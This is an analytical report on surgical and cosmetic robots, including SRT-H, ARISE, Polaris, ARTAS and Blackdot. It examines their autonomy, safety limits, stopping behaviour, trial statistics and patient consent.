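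Surgeons usually remove a gallbladder through a few small openings in the abdomen. They first deliberately cut the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery, which supplies the gallbladder with blood. Clips close each tube on both sides of the cut, because an open duct leaks bile and an open artery bleeds. SRT-H does only the clipping and cutting.

Axel Krieger, one of SRT-H's developers, had earlier helped build the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which stitched a live pig's intestine in 2022. That operation relied on specially marked tissue and a predetermined plan, according to Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins’ AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery*. STAR tracked near-infrared markers with a special endoscope, and its software planned the stitches on a 3D surface, so an engineer could in principle inspect the plan before the needle went in. SRT-H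 needs only ordinary colour video, which should make it easier to adapt to other operations, but it has no such plan to inspect.

### From words to movements

SRT-H controls a research version of da Vinci, the robot that normally follows a surgeon's hands. It consists of two models, which *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes in some detail. Every three seconds, the high-level model processes the five latest images from the endoscope and produces three outputs:

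- the next step in words, such as "place second clip on left tube"
- a yes-or-no flag for whether the robot needs to correct itself
- a correction in words, such as "move right arm to the right"

If the flag is "yes", the low-level model receives the correction; otherwise it receives the next step. It combines this instruction with images from the endoscope and two cameras on the robot's wrists to generate about two seconds of movement.

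*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into 17 steps. In the first, the left arm grasps the neck of the gallbladder and pulls, which spreads the two tubes apart. The next eight steps are on the left tube, usually the duct. The right arm closes one clip around the bottom of the tube, a second close to the first, and a third at the top. After each of the first two clips, it returns to its starting position, where a person loads another clip. After the third, it returns and a person swaps the clip applier for scissors. The arm then cuts the tube and returns again. The robot repeats these eight steps on the right tube, usually the artery.

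The robot sometimes aims incorrectly. In one video on the project website for *SRT-H* (2025), the clip applier reaches around both tubes. Closing it there would clip the artery together with the duct. The high-level model sets the flag to "yes" and issues a correction, and the low-level model moves the applier until its jaws surround only one tube. The flag then returns to "no" and the robot places the clip. Other videos show the applier overshooting a tube and the forceps missing the gallbladder.

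The high-level model predicted the next step with 97% accuracy and the flag with 95%, but it picked the right correction out of 18 only 70% of the time. A wrong correction may matter little while the jaws are open, because the model issues a new instruction three seconds later, but no later instruction can undo a cut.

### Whose movements the robot copied

The dataset that Hansen and colleagues later published contains 18,343 demonstrations from 34 pig gallbladders, though accounts of the experiment usually give about 16,000. In 5,155 of the demonstrations, the person deliberately started with the instruments in the wrong place and then showed how to recover. Krieger said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that his team had to anticipate the robot's small mistakes and add them to the data by hand. SRT-H therefore learned to recover mainly from mistakes that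 people expected.

Hansen and colleagues report that two research assistants with no clinical role made the recordings, after a surgical resident trained them. One assistant made about 94% of the demonstrations. This may not have hurt the robot's performance, since consistent movements are probably easier to imitate. But Krieger also said that the method lets a network "watch expert surgeons", and Fierce Biotech wrote that the videos showed Johns Hopkins surgeons. If the system is ever used on patients, a surgeon who told them it had learned from experts would be misinforming them.

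### Eight out of eight

SRT-H completed all 17 steps on each of the eight gallbladders. It corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science.

The developers point out that the chance of failure grows with the length of a procedure. If each step independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of completing all 17 is

*p*¹⁷

If each step succeeded 99% of the time, the robot would finish 84% of procedures, and would finish eight in a row only about a quarter of the time. Eight straight successes are therefore good evidence that individual steps rarely fail once the robot has had a chance to correct itself. They are much weaker evidence about whole operations, because a robot that failed in 31% of them would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

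The team also compared SRT-H with one expert surgeon. They altered the instruments so that they neither clipped nor cut, which let the surgeon and the robot work on the same tissue. The comparison therefore measured movement but not how well either one cut. The robot was nearly 41% slower, although its movements were shorter and smoother. Krieger said the team ran it slowly so that someone could intervene.

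"Without human intervention" also needs some qualification. People loaded the clips and changed the instruments, as a nurse would in an ordinary operation. In the training experiments, people also first separated the duct and artery from the surrounding tissue until both were clearly visible, and the test presumably started from the same point. ZME Science puts SRT-H at level 4 of autonomy. Kim and colleagues more modestly call their result "step-level autonomy", which seems right if a person has to expose the duct and artery before the robot starts.

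### What dead tissue leaves out

A dead pig's artery does not bleed, so if SRT-H left a clip too loose and then cut, the endoscope would still show a clean cut. In a living animal, blood might fill the view. The researchers added red dye, which the model had not encountered in training, and it still performed well. This tested whether the model could cope with a different-looking image, but not whether the robot could deal with an artery that keeps bleeding.

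In the recording sessions, a third robot arm held the tissue almost upright, a rack underneath kept it from tearing, and a clamp stopped bile from leaking out of the duct. In a living patient, breathing moves the organs, and the body's warmth can fog the lenses. The robot's wrist cameras are also too bulky to fit through the ports for keyhole surgery, so the team would need smaller cameras or a model that works without them.

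Tests on dead tissue also don't show how much harm the robot's mistakes could do. The forceps can miss a dead gallbladder and try again harmlessly, but in a patient the same miss might bruise the liver or tear the gallbladder and spill bile. The 100% success rate counts completed steps, so it would stay the same even if some of the six corrections per procedure followed an unintended injury. Aletta's adverse event rate similarly left out missed punctures, but its patients could report bruises.

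### One live pig

On December 24, 2025, the Chinese company Shanghai MicroPort MedBot had its Toumai robot operate on the bile duct of a live 30 kg pig. Neuron, an AI model with three billion parameters, controlled the robot. The company trained the model on 23,000 clips of surgical video. Firstpost's *China’s AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig* (2026) reports that the robot completed 88% of the steps on the first attempt and corrected itself to finish the rest.

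A live pig bleeds and breathes, so this was a harder test than SRT-H's. But the reports don't give the number of steps, so the 88% is hard to interpret. It could be 15 of 17 or 22 of 25. They also don't cover what went wrong in the other 12%, or whether the pig recovered. In living tissue, the first-attempt figure is more informative than the eventual success rate, because a failed attempt to clip or cut may already have injured the animal.

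The company described the operation as the first that a surgical robot had completed autonomously. Whether this is true depends on what counts as an operation. STAR had stitched a live pig's intestine three years earlier, and in August 2025 the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) announced that its system had held tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel in a live animal.

According to The Daily Tribune's *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention*, MedBot acknowledged that surgeons supervised throughout and could have intervened at any stage. It also warned that the demonstration is not direct evidence of safety or effectiveness in humans. No regulator had yet approved the system for autonomous surgery on people, and it had not entered human trials.

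### Where the permitted cut is written down

A learned robot still has a specification in the sense that some cuts are right and others wrong. But the demonstrations only imply it. In its simplest form, imitation learning adjusts a model to reduce its average error over *N* recorded moments:

average error = (1/*N*) × Σ |predicted movement − demonstrated movement|

This formula counts a two-millimetre error in empty space the same as one beside an artery, unless the engineers add a term that treats them differently.

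A September 2026 experiment suggests that this is a practical problem. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained robots to remove a rabbit's appendix and compared 31 designs in a simulator. In one series of designs, they let progressively more of the image-processing network adapt to the recordings. The average error on recordings outside the training set fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strayed more than 10 mm from its entry port rose from 6% to 69%. The design that best matched the surgeons' movements was therefore one of the most dangerous. The percentages are rough because each design had only 16 runs, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

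A model can also learn a rule that nobody meant to teach. Yee and colleagues didn't give their model data on whether the instrument's jaws were open or closed, because a model with that information learns "it is closed now, so keep closing". The recordings fit that rule, since jaws that are closing on tissue usually keep closing.

Some of SRT-H's specification is written down for people. The protocol told the research assistants where to put each clip. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a project that evaluates surgical robot policies in simulation, lists criteria for grading the same task. For a successful cut, the scissors must move between the second and third clips, pull the duct a few millimetres away and only then close. An engineer could turn some of these rules into a check that runs before every cut, but SRT-H's developers describe a low-level model that receives only a short instruction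 and the camera images.

The instruction refers to the "left tube", which is typically the duct, but the model has learned to find it by position rather than to recognize it as the duct. If the artery crosses the duct, "left" no longer distinguishes them. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of the pig tissues because of crossed or branching anatomy, and the eight test organs probably went through similar screening.

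So people decided when the robot should not proceed. Aletta turns patients away by itself, but SRT-H's high-level model has three outputs, and none of them is a decision to stop. A supervisor can override it by voice or touchscreen, and the team is exploring uncertainty estimates that would flag when the robot's output may be unreliable. These would help, although a model can also assign high confidence to a wrong output when the anatomy is unlike anything in its training data.

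The demonstrations contain few real cuts. To reuse each organ, the research assistants usually placed the scissors around a tube without fully closing them. They cut only in the last repetition of each cutting task, so 34 gallbladders with two tubes each gave at most 68 real cuts. In the other recordings, the researchers edited the data so that the jaws appeared to close at a steady rate. This was a sensible way to get thousands of demonstrations from a few dozen organs, and the robot did learn to cut. But SRT-H had very little real data on the intended injury itself and what the tissue does next.

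### Forbidden zones and force limits

Engineers can also write down what a robot must not do. A *forbidden zone* is a region that the software keeps an instrument from entering. Someone marks the region on a scan or a camera image, usually with a margin around it, and the software repeatedly calculates how far away the tip of the instrument is. The simplest version stops the robot at the margin. Another version removes only the part of the movement that leads inwards:

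**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **n**) **n**

Here **v** is the velocity the controller requests, **v**′ is the velocity the software allows, and **n** is an arrow of length one that points straight away from the zone. The software applies the formula only at the margin and only when **v** · **n** is negative, meaning the tip is approaching the zone. The tip can then slide along the boundary without crossing it. ROBODOC's safety volume, by contrast, was a region that the cutter's tip was not supposed to leave.

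A *force limit* stops the robot when a sensor measures too much resistance. The software doesn't need to know which tissue the instrument is touching. But a pull that the gallbladder withstands may tear a thin artery, so a single limit won't suit both. Force limits also give little protection against sharp scissors, which can cut the wrong tube without pushing hard.

An inspector can read such limits and test them one by one, which nobody can do with 18,000 demonstrations. But the limits are hard to write. In gallbladder removal, for example, the artery has to be off limits while the robot cuts the duct in step 8, but the robot has to cut the artery in step 16, so the forbidden zone has to change with the step. The software also has to find the artery in a moving image, which would probably require another learned model that can make mistakes too.

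The rabbit experiment did combine learning with fixed limits. A surgeon first operated on four live rabbits with hand-held instruments that carried motion sensors, which gave 849 usable recordings. The trained model then controlled two robot arms in four other live rabbits. It used electrosurgery, in which an electric current cuts and seals tissue, and the current could flow only if five conditions held:

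1. The model's request for current was above a set threshold.
2. It made the request twice in a row.
3. The jaws of the cutting instrument were closed.
4. The system was armed.
5. The operator's safety switch allowed it.

The robot was also set to abort if an instrument's shaft strayed more than 5 mm from the point where it entered the body. Under the model's control, the largest deviation was 0.84 mm. The robot completed the operation in three of the four rabbits. In the fourth, a separate limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before the model could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

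These limits protect the abdominal wall and prevent the current from firing by accident, but they don't check what is between the jaws. If the model had closed the jaws on healthy bowel and commanded current twice, the automatic checks would have let it burn the bowel, and only the surgeon could have stopped it. ROBODOC's limits had the same weakness.

In the rabbit experiment, the surgeon pressed a key to indicate each phase of the operation, because the software Yee and colleagues had built to recognize the current phase agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. The surgeon was therefore responsible for deciding when the robot should start to cut, while the model determined exactly where.

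### Who makes the first cut

SRT-H needed no opening incision because it operated on organs already outside the body, with an open frame in place of the ports. In the rabbit experiment, the surgeon placed the instruments through ports in the abdominal wall before handing over control. News reports of the MedBot and STAR operations don't mention who opened the pigs. In another study, *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026), humanoid robots removed the gallbladders of two live pigs, but surgeons and clinical fellows made the openings and a surgeon steered the robots from a console.

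Robots such as Aletta break the skin of living people by themselves. But there seems to be no published case of a robot autonomously making the incision that opens a living person's body for surgery, unless one counts lasers that cut the surface of the eye according to a surgeon's settings. There also seems to be no published case, as of December 2026, of a living person's tissue being cut by a robot that learned from demonstrations.

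In July 2025, Krieger said the next step for SRT-H was testing on live pigs, followed by a first study in humans if the robot proved safe and effective. He expected hospitals to get simpler autonomous functions sooner, such as suction and holding tissue. By then, the FDA had approved a camera that follows the surgery by itself while the surgeon controls the instruments.

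## Robots that inject and operate inside the eye

The front of the eye is transparent, so a machine can look inside without cutting it open. At a symposium in April 2026, Vance Thompson, a surgeon with ties to the robot maker ForSight Robotics, gave further reasons to automate eye surgery: eyes vary less in shape than other organs, and surgeons follow a fairly consistent routine on large numbers of patients (Hillman, 2026, *ASCRS symposium covers robotic surgery*).

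A surgical microscope shows a wide area of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, but makes it hard to judge how far an instrument is above it. *Toward comprehensive real-time scene understanding in ophthalmic surgery through multimodal image fusion* explains that microscopes with optical coherence tomography (OCT) have provided this depth information in the last decade. OCT uses reflected light to image cross-sections of tissue, with a depth resolution of micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). By contrast, the gallbladder robot SRT-H had only colour video.

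Surgeons need such measurements because the retina is about a quarter of a millimetre thick and, as *Robotising vitreoretinal surgeries* points out, does not regenerate. To inject a drug under the retina, a surgeon has to push a needle through it and stop at the next layer. The hole is deliberate, but going a fraction of a millimetre too deep can cause permanent unintended damage.

Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested their robot on pig eyes with the front half removed. *High-Precision Surgical Robotic System for Intraocular Procedures* (2025) describes four trials in which the robot first moved a very thin tube smoothly to about 1 mm above the retina. It then advanced the tube in steps of about one micrometre until the tube pierced the retina, while OCT images showed the remaining distance.

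### ARISE and the position of the needle tip

The Autonomous Robotic System for Intraocular Surgery (ARISE) can inject under the retina, as surgeons do for some gene therapies, or into a retinal vein, without a surgeon steering it. A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation described it in *Science Robotics* in January 2026. Vein injections might help people with a blocked retinal vein, which can blind them. ICT&health's *Autonomous robot takes a step towards high precision eye surgery* (2026) calls this treatment promising but technically extremely complex.

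Quast, in *No Hands on Deck*, describes how ARISE locates its instrument. One algorithm combines several views of the inside of the eye, reconciling differences between the images and correcting for misalignments as things move. Another combines readings from sensors that differ in range, in the size of their errors and in how often they measure. It gives some sensors more weight than others. In the simplest textbook version of this idea, the software calculates

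position = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) ÷ (w₁ + w₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two readings and each weight w is 1 divided by the square of that sensor's typical error. Suppose a camera puts the tip 100 micrometres above the retina with a typical error of 40, and OCT puts it at 60 with a typical error of 10. The combined estimate is about 62, close to the better sensor. ARISE has to consider more than error, because an accurate sensor is little use if the needle is out of its range or its last reading is old.

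In tests on pig eyes and living animals, ARISE succeeded in 100% of its injections under the retina, into the central retinal vein and into the smaller branch veins. Quast and China Daily's *Chinese researchers develop eye surgery robot* (2026) both give the percentage but not the number of injections. If there were only a few, a perfect score is weak evidence of a low failure rate, as with SRT-H's eight successes out of eight.

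Still, 100% is high for this task. *Surgical Approaches to Retinal Gene Therapy* (2025) summarizes an experiment on 72 pig eyes. Injections under the retina succeeded in 73.7% of eyes with a person-controlled robot and 61.8% by hand. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the robot clearly reduced leakage, from 66.7% to 14.3%. A Johns Hopkins robot that injects retinal veins by itself succeeded in 90% of still pig eyes and 83% of moving ones, according to Electronics360. The 83% figure comes from only six eyes.

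ARISE also reduced positioning errors by 79.87% compared with working by hand and by 54.61% compared with a surgeon steering a robot. If both percentages use the same measure of error, an error of 100 micrometres by hand would fall to about 44 with a surgeon steering the robot and about 20 with ARISE. Roughly 70% of the improvement would then come from using a robot arm, and the rest from letting the robot steer itself.

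### Ten cataract operations in El Salvador

ARISE's published tests did not include people. In October 2025 Horizon Surgical Systems, a company that grew out of UCLA, announced the first robotic cataract operations on people, done with its Polaris system. Uday Devgan, a surgeon from Los Angeles, used it to operate on one eye in each of ten patients at a clinic in El Salvador.

A cataract is a clouding of the eye's lens, which sits in a thin capsule. The surgeon makes small cuts in the cornea, opens the front of the capsule, breaks up the lens with an ultrasound probe and puts an artificial lens in its place. The back of the capsule, a few millimetres behind the front, should stay intact.

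UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Research Leads to World’s First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery* (2025) describes the surgeon steering the instruments from a cockpit in the operating room while watching a 3D screen. Devgan controlled the robot throughout five of the operations. In the other five, he controlled it for part of the operation and only supervised for the rest, according to Krader's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*.

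Only one autonomous step seems to have been described publicly. Dr Waltz, who worked on safety for Horizon, told EyeWorld (2026) that in the later cases the surgeon did most of the work but let the robot do "a little bit of sculpting" (carving into the lens before breaking it up). Devgan has also shown footage of the robot doing specific parts of an operation while he only watched, but Hillman's account doesn't name the parts. There is no sign that Polaris made the opening cuts by itself.

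Devgan nonetheless told EyeWorld that the surgeon "is in control the entire time". That is true if control includes being able to intervene, but a patient would probably take it to mean that the surgeon is moving the instrument.

Sculpting was a sensible step to automate first. The surgeon will remove the lens anyway, so a slightly crooked groove does no lasting damage unless it reaches the capsule. OCT can also show how deep the groove is.

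In The Ophthalmologist's *Robotic Surgery* (2025), Devgan imagined programming the robot to stay 50 micrometres from the back of the capsule. By April 2026 he was describing settings that would keep it only 5 micrometres away. But UCLA's engineers measured the tool-tip accuracy of a laboratory robot at 53 micrometres, more than ten times that margin. Polaris may do better, and live OCT could correct some of the error. Until someone publishes evidence that Polaris is accurate enough, a margin of 5 micrometres looks too optimistic.

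### What the patients agreed to

The trial is registered as *An Early Feasibility, Prospective, Single-Arm Study of the Polaris System* (NCT06990074), with a start date of September 23, 2025. Horizon plans to enrol 30 people, and the ten patients in El Salvador were apparently the first.

According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the record, participants must sign a consent form, and the trial excludes people too cognitively impaired to give informed consent. The record, which doesn't include the form, describes the surgeon using Polaris at every stage and never mentions the robot acting by itself. If the form had the same wording, some patients may not have known that the robot would make some of the decisions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice would also have expected a warning about unknown risks, as it did for ROBODOC, though its rulings don't apply in El Salvador.

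The protocol also calls for general anaesthesia, whereas most cataract patients stay awake with a numbed eye. These patients needed cataract surgery anyway, but they probably accepted the risks of a general anaesthetic because a robot was operating. The anaesthetic keeps them from moving suddenly while an instrument is in the eye. They also can't withdraw consent once the operation has begun, so what they hear beforehand matters more than it does with Aletta.

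### Results so far

Horizon reported no adverse events in the ten operations. Dr Quesada, who helped screen the patients and cared for them afterwards, told EyeWorld that all ten eyes had 20/20 or 20/25 vision. These were favourable cases, because the trial accepts only uncomplicated cataracts and excludes people with floppy irises, poorly dilating pupils, unstable lenses or previous eye surgery.

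In Ophthalmology 360's *Meet the team behind the world’s first robotic cataract surgery*, Devgan mentions an iris that bulged out of place and an artificial lens in the wrong position, both of which he corrected using the robot. Neither counted as an adverse event. That may be fair if they left no damage, but it means a record of zero adverse events can include mistakes.

Ten patients are too few to establish safety. Waltz told EyeWorld that the team had not yet shown high enough efficiency and safety. Devgan, an investor in Horizon, is more enthusiastic but also notes the small number of patients. Waltz and Quesada disclose ties to Horizon too.

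Horizon planned to complete the trial by October 2026, but there seem to be no published results beyond the first ten patients. Meanwhile, the company has added a second arm that works inside the eye and made the robot smaller. Polaris is still investigational and lacks FDA approval, as Devgan acknowledged in CataractCoach's *2745* (2025).

ForSight's robot has since completed 12 human cataract operations in Manila. Yu-Hsuan Huang, an eye surgeon who founded a company developing AI for cataract robots, classes both ForSight's robot and Polaris as systems a surgeon controls remotely. In Krader's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Robotic Cataract Surgery*, Huang says current systems lack true decision-making and can't manage complications. Huang's description fits most of what Polaris did in El Salvador, but not the sculpting.

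### Lasers that cut to a surgeon's settings

Automated incisions in the eye are much older than Polaris. In LASIK, an operation to correct eyesight, the surgeon sets the size and depth of a flap in the cornea, and a laser cuts it. The surgeon then lifts the flap, and a second laser reshapes the tissue underneath.

The reshaping laser tracks the eye hundreds of times a second, according to Healio's *Safer procedures, less surgeon stress possible with robot-assisted cataract surgery* (2024). It shifts its beam to follow small movements and pauses if the eye moves too far. The flap laser usually holds the eye still with a suction ring and stops if the suction breaks.

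Neda Shamie, a surgeon with ties to the manufacturer LENSAR, said at the April symposium that the company's ALLY laser system for cataract surgery evaluates each cataract and adjusts the laser's energy and pattern. The French company KERANOVA is developing a robotic laser for the same operation, and surgeons have tested its usability in a simulated operating room, according to CoordinaTEF's *Proving a Cataract Surgery Robot Is Safe in Surgeons’ Hands*.

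A laser is unusually easy to stop because the cutting ends when the beam goes off, and no instrument remains in the eye. An unfinished flap can force the surgeon to postpone the operation, but the cut doesn't get deeper while the surgeon decides what to do. Lasers are therefore good evidence that patients will accept an automated cut, but poor evidence about robots that put a needle or probe inside the eye.

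### How far a needle travels before anyone reacts

Devgan puts a surgeon's reaction time at 160 to 200 milliseconds and the robot's at around 20. These are estimates from an interview, but they are good enough for a rough calculation. Before anyone or anything reacts, a needle travels

distance = speed × reaction time

The speeds in the table are examples. The last column allows a full second, because a supervisor has to recognize that a movement is wrong before reacting to it.

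| Needle speed | Robot, 20 milliseconds | Alert surgeon, 200 milliseconds | Supervisor, 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm per second | 0.002 mm | 0.02 mm | 0.1 mm |
| 1 mm per second | 0.02 mm | 0.2 mm | 1 mm |
| 5 mm per second | 0.1 mm | 1 mm | 5 mm |

At 1 mm per second, the needle would move almost the full thickness of the retina before even an alert supervising surgeon reacted. At a tenth of that speed, the surgeon would have a reasonable chance of stopping it in time. Slowing down near the retina, as UCLA's robot did, therefore improves safety more than telling the surgeon to pay attention.

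Injection is harder if the eye moves towards the needle. John Hovanesian, who moderated the April symposium and also has ties to Horizon, listed unexpected patient movement among the challenges for these robots. *Deep Learning-Enhanced Robotic Subretinal Injection with Real-Time Retinal Motion Compensation* (2025) describes a robot that predicts the retina's motion and moves the needle with it. The robot injected pig eyes by itself, but its controller can handle only small changes in speed. Its image software is also less accurate once the needle is inside the retina, when an error would do the most damage.

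The software should therefore handle fast errors, while a supervisor is more useful for slow ones, such as a lens that won't rotate. Dr Chang, an adviser to the field with ties to ForSight, suggested to EyeWorld that a surgeon might confirm each major step before the robot starts the next. This would give the surgeon time to think while the robot can safely wait. Chang also imagines one surgeon overseeing a group of autonomous robots, which would make such checkpoints almost essential.

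Devgan expects that supervisors may eventually work thousands of miles away. Sending a picture over 3,000 miles of optical fibre and a command back would take about 50 milliseconds in total, even with no other delays. The greater problem is that a distant surgeon can't move the robot aside and finish by hand, as Devgan could have done in El Salvador.

### Stopping with an instrument inside

A stop command normally makes a robot hold still. This is safe while the needle is above the retina, with enough room for the eye to move. Once the needle is in the tissue, holding still is safe only if the eye is still too. If a breath lifts the retina by 0.2 mm, a needle stopped halfway through it can come out the other side or tear the hole wider.

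Pulling the needle straight back is often better, but the right direction depends on the eye's current position, and the robot may have stopped because it lost track of that. Withdrawing from a vein can also leave a hole that bleeds. Detaching the needle, as Aletta does, would probably be worse in the eye, because a loose needle could swing around its entry point and scrape the retina.

The right way for the robot to stop therefore depends on where the needle tip is. The Johns Hopkins robot can detect when its needle touches a vein and when it enters. A robot would need this kind of information to choose between backing away and holding its position relative to the vein.

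Stopping the arm may not stop the treatment either. During an injection, the pump has to stop as well, and no command can bring back fluid already under the retina. In the first Polaris operations, the robot held Devgan's usual ultrasound probe, which ran from a separate standard machine with its own foot pedal. A command that froze only the arm would have left the probe's ultrasound and suction running until Devgan released the pedal. He expects a single system to eventually control both the robot and the probe, which would let one command stop them in a safe order. Stopping everything at once could be dangerous, because the fluid flowing into the eye helps keep the capsule away from the probe.

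A simpler approach is to prevent the eye from moving relative to the robot. Polaris used one arm to hold the eye and another to operate. *Structured-Light-Based Robotic System with Pre-Fixation for Automated Intravitreal Injection*, by Meng, Li and colleagues, describes a robot for routine drug injections through the white of the eye that similarly fixes the eye in place before inserting the needle. A firm hold can't keep the retina perfectly still, but it makes freezing the needle a much safer response.

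## Hair transplants and tattoos: injury without a medical purpose

Robots now perform hair transplants and tattoos, breaking the skin hundreds or thousands of times in a session. People who get these procedures would usually be physically fine without them, whereas eye surgery patients usually have a disease that will get worse without surgery.

### How ARTAS takes hair from a scalp

In men with pattern baldness, hair at the back of the head usually keeps growing, even after a surgeon moves it to the front. It grows in follicular units, clusters of mostly one to three hairs. The surgeon cuts around each unit with a small circular punch and lifts it out. Large transplants need more than 2,000 units, and removing them is tiring work. The American company Restoration Robotics built the ARTAS robot to automate it.

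A physician positions the robot's arm over the scalp, where staff have trimmed the hair short and stretched the skin with a tensioner. In the procedure described in *A Comparative Study on the Application of Robotic Hair Restoration Technology* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), two cameras then image the hairs, and software works out their number, angle and direction and selects units to take. A sharp inner needle pierces the skin's surface. A blunt outer needle then rotates around the unit and separates it from surrounding tissue, with less risk of slicing through the roots. Suction carries the unit to a container.

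The surgeon can adjust the depth and angle of both needles at any time. Newer versions of the robot also make the holes for the transplanted hair and put the hair in. According to *Comprehensive Review on Hair Loss and Restorative Techniques*, the operator programs a digital plan of where the hair should go. FDA (2018) documents show that the settings for this step include density, angle and puncture depth, and the robot controls the depth with its cameras and two independent touch sensors. The robot therefore chooses individual follicles within limits the surgeon sets on the injury.

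### Four clearances and a narrow pass

The FDA first cleared ARTAS in April 2011 through the 510(k) route. The submission, reproduced in Innolitics' *K103428 · Restoration Robotics, Inc* (2011), claimed substantial equivalence to two earlier devices, a hair-transplant system and a version of the bone-milling robot ROBODOC. The FDA classified ARTAS as a "stereotaxic instrument", a category it defines as frames for positioning probes in the brain or elsewhere in the nervous system.

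The clinical evidence came from 36 men at two American clinics. Nine months after surgery, hair harvested by the robot survived about as well as hair harvested by hand. A second clearance in February 2013 allowed the robot to make the recipient holes, and one in March 2018 allowed it to implant the hair. 510k Database's *K173358 ARTAS System* (2018) lists four clearances for the company in all. The robot is approved only for men diagnosed with male pattern hair loss who have straight black or brown hair, presumably because the cameras need contrast and curly hair is harder to follow under the skin.

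The trial supporting the 2018 clearance tested implantation on 30 people. Each received 140 hairs from the robot in one patch of scalp and 140 by hand in another. After nine months, an average of 83.2 hairs (59%) had survived in the robot's patch and 91.4 (65%) in the hand-implanted patch.

The company had to show that the robot was *non-inferior*, meaning not worse by more than a chosen margin, in this case 14 hairs. The average difference was 8.2 hairs with a standard deviation of 17.23, so the upper limit on the true difference was

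8.2 + 1.70 × 17.23 ÷ √30 ≈ 13.5

where 1.70 is the multiplier for one-sided 95% confidence with 30 people. The robot passed by half a hair. But the same figures are also fairly strong evidence that it was worse than a person, because a gap this large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time if the two methods were equally good. A patient who hears that the robot is "non-inferior" might not realise that he could expect about six fewer surviving hairs in every hundred. Each lost hair also came out of a hole at the back of his head.

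Neither trial recorded any adverse events, although patients had symptoms afterwards. In the 2018 trial, the principal investigator classed all of these symptoms as common side effects of a hair transplant. That may be reasonable, but it means the count of zero leaves out any injuries the investigator expected.

### Holes that yield no hair

The usual measure of damage in hair harvesting is the *transection rate*, the share of hairs that the punch cuts through. Early results for ARTAS were good. In *Commentary on Robotic FUE in Hair Transplantation*, Bernstein (2015) cites an average of 6.6% in 20 cases and says this compares favourably with manual techniques. In *Characteristics of robotically harvested hair follicles in Koreans* (2014), the robot cut through 590 of 12,017 hairs, or 4.9%, but the study did not compare this with manual harvesting.

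Zhu and colleagues did make that comparison, in 13 men in Shanghai. They randomly assigned one side of the back of each man's head to ARTAS and the other to an experienced surgeon using a motorised handheld punch. The totals in the first three rows are calculated from their figures for each patient.

| | ARTAS | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Holes punched | 11,767 | 10,119 |
| Usable units | 9,616 | 9,072 |
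| Holes per 100 usable units | 122 | 112 |
| Hairs cut through | 13.2% | 14.0% |
| Extracted units discarded | 10.7% | 5.5% |
| Units with a single hair | 27% | 8% |

Both transection rates are far above the earlier ones. Sampling location explains little of the difference. The Korean researchers sampled only the central part of the donor area, where hair tends to be better, but ARTAS cut through 12.1% of hairs in the middle area in Shanghai too. The surgeon's rate was just as high, so the patients or the method of counting probably differed.

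The transection rate also leaves out holes that yield nothing. The robot made 22 of these for every 100 usable units, compared with 12 for the surgeon. In a transplant of 2,000 units, the robot would make about 200 more holes than the surgeon. Zhu and colleagues report that the difference in yield was not statistically significant, but this seems to be a mistake. The robot's yield was lower in 12 of the 13 men, and a paired test on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.004.

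The robot discarded more units overall than the surgeon because it chose far more single-hair units, which are worthless once the punch cuts their only hair. Its cutting was not to blame, since 30% of single-hair units were useless on the robot's side and 39% on the surgeon's, and the robot also did slightly better with units of two or three hairs. Surgeons want some single hairs for a natural-looking hairline, but probably not so many. In an earlier study that Zhu and colleagues cite, the robot harvested many more units with several hairs when a person guided its selection. The specification for ARTAS therefore has to cover follicle selection as well as needle depth, because selection also affects how many needless holes a patient gets.

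### A tattoo machine that tests the skin first

A tattoo needle has to leave ink in the dermis, the layer below the surface of the skin. If it stops too soon, the tattoo fades, and if it goes too deep, the ink spreads and blurs the lines. The right depth varies by person and by body part.

Blackdot, a startup in Austin, Texas, has built a tattoo machine that works out the needle depth for each client. It first tattooed a person in 2019, and a New York studio, Bang Bang, has since used it. According to TechEBlog's *Blackdot AI Tattoo Machine*, a camera and a laser map the skin, and the machine makes a few test dots, each 0.25 mm across. HotHardware's *3D Printing Is Cool But Check Out This $10K Automatic Robot Tattoo* reports that software compares these dots with a database of skin to choose the depth and number of punctures for each dot of the design.

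Aletta can measure a vein with ultrasound before it breaks the skin, but Blackdot has to injure the client slightly with test dots to find the right puncture depth. The dots count as intended injuries because this method of setting the depth requires them. They seem worthwhile if a few hidden dots prevent thousands of punctures at the wrong depth.

A human operator still runs the session, helping the client choose a location, applying a stencil, loading an artist's design and setting its size. Blackdot's founder, Joel Pennington, says in Dezeen's *Blackdot tattoo machine* that the machine "performs the work of a tattooist – but not a tattoo artist". New Atlas reports that the machine makes only greyscale tattoos on fairly flat areas, such as the front and back of the arms and legs. This limit is sensible because depth is harder to control on curved skin.

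Pennington told Inked that the needle goes no deeper than necessary. That is the right aim, but the claim is the company's own description of its product. Clients considering ARTAS can at least look up how many hairs it damaged.

### A risk test with no benefit to weigh

European law has a category for products that resemble medical devices but have no medical purpose. Annex XVI of the Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), lists six groups: contact lenses and other items for the eye, implants that change the body's shape, skin fillers, equipment for removing fat, lasers and similar equipment for treating skin, and brain stimulators.

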